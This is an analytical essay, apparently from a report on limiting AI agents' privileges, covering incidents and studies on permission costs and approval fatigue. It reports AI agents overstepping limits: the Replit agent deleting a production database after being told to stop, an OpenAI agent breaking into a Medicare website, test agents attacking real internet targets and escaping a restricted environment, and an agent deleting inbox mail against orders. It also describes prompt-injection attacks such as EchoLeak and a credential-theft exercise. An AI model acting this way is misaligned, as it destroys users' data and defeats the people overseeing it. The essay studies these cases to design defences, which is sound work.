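The clearest AI case involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent had permission to delete live data, although its task did not require it. The ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, so nothing enforced it.

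If the agent could have reached only a separate development database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced such a separation soon afterwards. Lemkin restored the data from an earlier version, so being able to undo the agent's actions also limited the harm.

EchoLeak, by contrast, was a flaw that an outsider could have exploited. Aim Security found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. An attacker could send an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

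Copilot could read everything the employee could, it brought outsiders' emails into the same context as internal files, and its answers could carry data out of the company. Willison warns against this combination. Copilot could not send email, so a review of its tools alone could have missed this route for data to leave. Microsoft's attack detector, its link filter and its list of sites from which an answer could load content all failed.

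Answering a question about an internal project requires internal files but rarely a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack "fails by design" if an assistant never uses emails from unknown outside senders to answer such questions. They recommend using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user asks. Giving the assistant access to fewer files would also have reduced how much it could leak.

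Their support for this is theoretical, since they worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack. Their table of defences also lists the internal-only default as failing against the final leak, which seems to contradict the claim that the attack would fail. This may be because the table covers each step separately, and a rule about sources can't stop a leak once hostile text is in the context. A limit on outgoing connections would still be useful at that point.

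The third incident involved an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. In June 2026, while researching medical spending, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On the Medicare site, it retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company also said in a statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

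The agent's main privilege was the ability to send requests to websites. It needed web access only to read published statistics, not to create files on a government server. An egress allowlist might not have helped, because a site with Medicare statistics would obviously be on an allowlist for research into medical spending. A narrower limit would have been to give the agent downloaded copies of the published data, or a tool that could run only a few approved searches on the site. The agent might then have failed to answer a question that depended on data it could not get, and a person could have decided whether to request access.

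Better records might have led to a faster response, though they would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected it.

### Agents tested with internet access

Safety testers sometimes grant broad privileges to learn what a model could do in an attacker's hands. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests in which agents had to break into simulated networks. The agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were disabled, conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive. OpenAI (2026), which supplied one of the models, explains that internet access allowed the agents to download tools, as a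 human attacker would. The prompt specified which networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how they could use the internet.

According to AISI figures quoted by Cyber Daily, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

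These counts do not apply directly to an office assistant, because the testers had told the agents to attack something and had removed safeguards. The split between the two models also depends partly on how many runs each had. The agents' intentions are unclear too. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers did not yet know when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

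The test illustrates how a privilege granted for one purpose can be used for another. A local collection of approved tools would have met the need for downloads without giving the agents access to the whole internet, although it would have made the test less realistic. All 122 runs had internet access, so the results do not show how the agents would have behaved with only the local collection.

A limit can also be missing when everyone believes it is in place. OpenAI describes a separate exercise by Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular intended to keep the exercise off the internet and told the models they had no access, but a configuration error left them connected. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Testers could reduce this risk by trying to reach the internet from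 inside the environment before they start a model there.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing also escaped an environment with restricted network access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SBS covered the intrusion in *'Literally terrifying'*.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often limits fail, because a limit that works usually leaves little to report. If the office assistant tries to forward the contract and the mail tool blocks it, the only trace may be a line in a log, whereas a successful theft may lead to an investigation and news coverage.

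Suppose that a limit stops 900 of 1,000 attacks, and that the public hears about 1% of the attacks it stops and 50% of those that succeed. These figures are invented, but they show how large the distortion can be. The share of reported attacks in which the limit failed would be

(100 × 0.5) ÷ (100 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.01) = 50 ÷ 59 ≈ 85%,

although the limit actually failed against only 10%.

Successful attacks do not always become known either. The review that identified the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents it missed. The public also depends heavily on AI companies to disclose incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was still developing a framework for reporting them.

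The choice of examples can also make least privilege look better than it is. People illustrating the principle naturally choose incidents in which a component had too much access. If Priya paid a false invoice because of a misleading summary, the case would be a poor illustration because the assistant needed all the privileges it used. If she never discovered the fraud, there would be no case to study. Incidents chosen for their excess privileges cannot show what share of all incidents such privileges cause.

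Anyone who claims that a limit would have prevented a particular loss is assuming that the company would have set the limit correctly, that users would not have removed it to get their work done, and that the attacker or agent would not have found another way to do the same harm.

The last assumption is fairly safe for the Replit incident, because an agent that deletes a database by mistake is not looking for another way to do so. It is less safe for EchoLeak, because an attacker would have had a reason to keep trying. It is weakest for the Medicare breach, because the agent had already moved from one health agency to another after its first attempts failed, and blocking the Medicare site alone might only have sent it to a third agency. The estimates for OpenSSH and Chromium are also counterfactuals, except for the one attack that Barth and colleagues tried themselves.

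Researchers could test some of these claims by rebuilding an incident and running it with and without the proposed limit. Reddy and Gujral plan to release a system similar to Copilot for this purpose. Such a test could settle whether the limit stops the original attack. Researchers would also have to let the attack adapt to the limit to find out whether an attacker could get around it.

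## What the limits cost and why excess privilege persists

A limit prevents a loss only while people leave it in place, and people often remove limits that get in the way of their work. When an AI office assistant needs to do something its limits don't allow, the system can refuse, and the task fails, or it can interrupt the employee to ask. Somebody can write a better rule beforehand, which takes work, or a second model can judge each case, which takes computing and time. A company can exchange one of these drawbacks for another, but it can seldom avoid all four.

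### The four costs

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of these limits by counting failed tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite losses of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo from systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, and some losses on AgentDyn and INFUSE were larger. They consider the usual comparison unfair because restricted agents had to finish without human help, while unrestricted ones ran as if nobody would ever need to approve their actions. Real products such as GitHub Copilot do ask for approval, so unrestricted agents also require human attention, which the comparison leaves out.

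The amount of extra computing depends mainly on whether a model does the checking. Progent made about 15 times as many model calls in one test, whereas a checker written in ordinary code makes none. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), each action judged by a commercial model cost $0.22 on average. Ordinary code can be slow too. Jing's checker looked up earlier approvals in a log, and it took 676 milliseconds to find the oldest of 50,000 entries, or 228 after a rewrite.

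Isolation can also make a product less reliable. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company at first ran its office agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine and used the machine only to run the agent's code.

Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A model can do some of this work, but it makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools into plain categories, such as spending money or deleting things, so that users could write one rule per category. In a simulation, a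 rule banning a category missed 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

Yan also measured interruptions, using a simulated day of email, travel and payments. People who approved each of the agent's 18 actions spent 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action. Others first wrote standing rules, which reduced approval requests to an average of 10.9. They spent 129 seconds in total, including writing the rules, but the difference could be due to chance. The time saved should grow over many days, because people write the rules only once.

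### A study of separation of duties

Jing's study measures both security and lost work. It applies separation of duties, which means that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action, to agents that run commands on a computer. The work is divided among four roles. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate, made of ordinary code with 17 rules, allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. A privileged executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. The agent cannot change the gate, the rules or the log.

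The planner can submit a command as text or as a structured request that specifies the operation, full file paths and arguments. The gate can check a structured request without working out what a command line would do. Each approval works once, and only for the exact file the gate examined. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that an agent could reuse an old approval, or get a script approved and then replace it.

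The study assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. Its 313 cases include 54 legitimate tasks, as well as dangerous commands, disguised versions of them, tampering with approvals, and deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could run.

| Arrangement | Disguised commands that got through | Legitimate tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
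| Direct execution (baseline) | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules over command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check that the file is unchanged | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The file check raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3% but made no difference to disguised commands, which are a different kind of attack. Separation of duties among the four roles let 36 disguised commands through, and the sandbox stopped 27 of them.

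Jing also tested three models with only a prompt telling them to require approval before anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These rates overstate how often the models allowed commands without asking, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming an agent might approve its own request. Jing scored the gate the same way, so an attentive human approver could have improved both results.

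The limits blocked six of the 54 legitimate tasks. Jing's first figure was 11 (20.4%), but the simulated sandbox had wrongly treated five tasks that only read files as attempts to write. The gate had allowed the other six, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted writing in fewer folders. A company could recover some of these tasks by making the two sets of folders match. The count treats every request for approval as granted, so it leaves out the disruption to the people asked.

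The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 66 provided a usable test and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The five were not the ones the model had predicted, so the similar rates are weaker support for the model than they appear. One of the five commands deleted a file on another drive, where the sandbox did not prevent deletion. The study had a single author and used one Windows computer, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

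### Approval fatigue

A system can ask a person to approve actions that no rule covers, but frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

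Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

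Sandboxing reduces the number of permission requests because the agent can work freely inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer requests in the company's own use.

But fewer requests do not necessarily make people more careful. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these, while those who wrote standing rules blocked 39.6%. The second group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system did ask, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Yan did not establish why. Part of the reason may be that participants disagreed with Yan about which actions were excessive, since everyone in the second group who was asked to approve a call to the airport about a flight did so.

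*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on research with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product should therefore be cautious about learning a user's preferences from past approvals.

### How interruptions lead to broad access

Users tired of approving commands can tell the system to stop asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in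 about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic, experienced users let it do so roughly twice as often, though they also interrupt it more.

Users may grant broad access to avoid being asked about harmless requests, but the same grant covers harmful ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options widen what the system trusts without drawing attention to it. Requests are also often hard to judge. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approval covers whatever code the script contains.

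*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not give the user enough information. The reports show that a strict default gives little protection once people have switched it off, but they cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

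### Why unused permissions accumulate

An employee who asks her AI assistant to sort out a problem with a supplier doesn't know whether it will need an old invoice, the delivery records or a colleague's calendar. This becomes clear as the assistant works. She could approve each permission when it is needed, or the company could grant them all at the start.

A list of permissions is also a poor guide to what a user wants. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Permission to delete branches would not have shown which copies the user meant. An agent may also try another way after being refused, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this feels like overreach when the user objected to the action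 itself.

Once a company grants a permission, nobody has much reason to remove it, because people complain about missing permissions but not about unnecessary ones. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper for the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes that policy owners may grant too much access to avoid support tickets.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance each year that someone will need a currently unused permission, and that not having it would cost £2,000 in lost work. The expected cost of removing the permission is £200. If keeping it adds a 0.1% chance of a £500,000 loss, the expected cost of keeping it is £500, so the company should remove it. But the administrator who removes it will get the complaints, and will probably never learn of an attack that the removal prevented.

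Permissions that expire after each task would prevent the build-up, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they fit poorly with recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Silverlock proposes approving a template for each kind of task, so that the number of policies depends on how many kinds of task there are, not how often the agent runs. Software then uses activity records to suggest changes to the templates, and a person decides whether to approve them. Repeated refusals alone do not justify a wider template, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to future tasks.

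### Who bears the cost

Different people control different limits. The developer trains the model, the company that deploys it usually controls the sandbox and network, tool providers decide how finely others can restrict their tools, and the employee grants access to her accounts. Each can choose limits that burden someone else. If a tool provider offers only a single permission that covers both reading and deleting mail, the company must either accept the extra risk or do without the tool. If a developer relies on approval requests, the employee has to review them.

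Isolation can similarly shift problems elsewhere. Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, but it also kept out the security software that companies use to watch for attacks. Their security teams had to rely on activity logs they could retrieve afterwards.

A limit also suits some users better than others. Anthropic expects programmers, but not office workers, to understand a shell command, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, compared them with five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. An employee may therefore be responsible for an agent's access without having a practical way to restrict it.

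### The case for broad access

A general agent is valuable because it can do work that nobody planned for, and every limit set in advance rules out some of that work. Anthropic writes that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, the shell and the network. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine and has made its developers more productive. As agents take on work that once needed a whole team, limits on them prevent more useful work.

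On this view, developers should make models more robust first. A robust model protects users on tasks that nobody foresaw, needs no configuration, and leaves the user nothing to switch off. The best models also rarely fail in some tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm working for Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If the remaining risk is that low, a company may lose more from daily blocked work than from rare attacks.

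The figures support this view less strongly than they seem to. The same attacks had a 19.03% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so the argument depends on which model a company uses. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

Resistance to injected text also doesn't help when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step was to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would protect against such an attack.

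### Limits that vary with the possible harm

Some limits let an agent do more without supervision, so robustness does not have to come first. If a system can establish that an action is safe, it doesn't need a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, counting the approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completed and the share of tasks it completed with none. Their system, Prudentia, adds to FIDES a planner that uses the rules to try to avoid steps that would need approval.

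| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when data labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Total task completion was about the same or better with Prudentia. The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, which is doubtful given the evidence on approval fatigue. But an agent that asks for approval less often depends less on people making the right decision.

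Strict limits can also be reserved for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Claude Code's auto mode reviews shell commands and outside connections, but it lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review, because the user can undo those edits. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of instructions for agents that repeat a job and found that 36% included human approval, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions and changes to live systems. Silverlock would tighten limits during a task. For example, once an agent had read protected data, it would lose its outside connections until the task ended.

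This approach depends on estimating the possible harm well, and a model will sometimes get the estimate wrong. In an earlier test, auto mode's reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

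### Three tasks for the office assistant

| | Summarise one document | Arrange a meeting with a supplier | Manage a mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The document and the reader | The people and the purpose | Little beyond the mailbox itself |
| Access needed | Read one file | Read one email thread and free times, write to one address, add one event | Read and sort all new mail, draft and send replies |
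| Approvals | None | One, before the invitation goes out | Only for actions that are hard to undo or reach new people |
| Main cost of limits | Almost none | An occasional extra approval | Lost work and upkeep of rules |

When the employee attaches a document and asks for a summary, the assistant doesn't need mailbox, memory or network access. She loses nothing if the assistant lacks that access, so removing it is worthwhile even if the risk of attack is tiny. Making the assistant more robust would not change this, because broad access would still not improve the summary.

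Arranging a meeting takes a little more. The company can write one template for all meeting requests and fill in the supplier's address from its own directory. If the supplier asks to include a colleague, the assistant has to ask the employee about the new address. She has reason to look at this request because it is the only unexpected one.

The trade-off changes when she asks the assistant to manage her mailbox. It then needs private data, mail from strangers and a way to send messages, and much of what it should do depends on the mail's contents. Suppose it takes 100 actions a day. At Yan's eight seconds each, approving them all would take her about 13 minutes, and she would soon stop reading the requests. If only ten of the actions are hard to undo or involve someone new, approving just those would take 80 seconds.

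She may also want the assistant to do ten jobs listed in a colleague's email. Kolluri and colleagues' design lets her approve the email once instead of approving each action separately. But if the email contains a hidden instruction, her approval makes that instruction trusted too. The system should therefore show her the exact text it will treat as trusted, and still ask her before making a payment or sending a message to a new address.

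Some limits cause little inconvenience even for this task. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The company can give the assistant a tool that moves mail to a recoverable folder and no tool that empties the folder. The employee then never has to approve a deletion and can reverse a wrong one herself.
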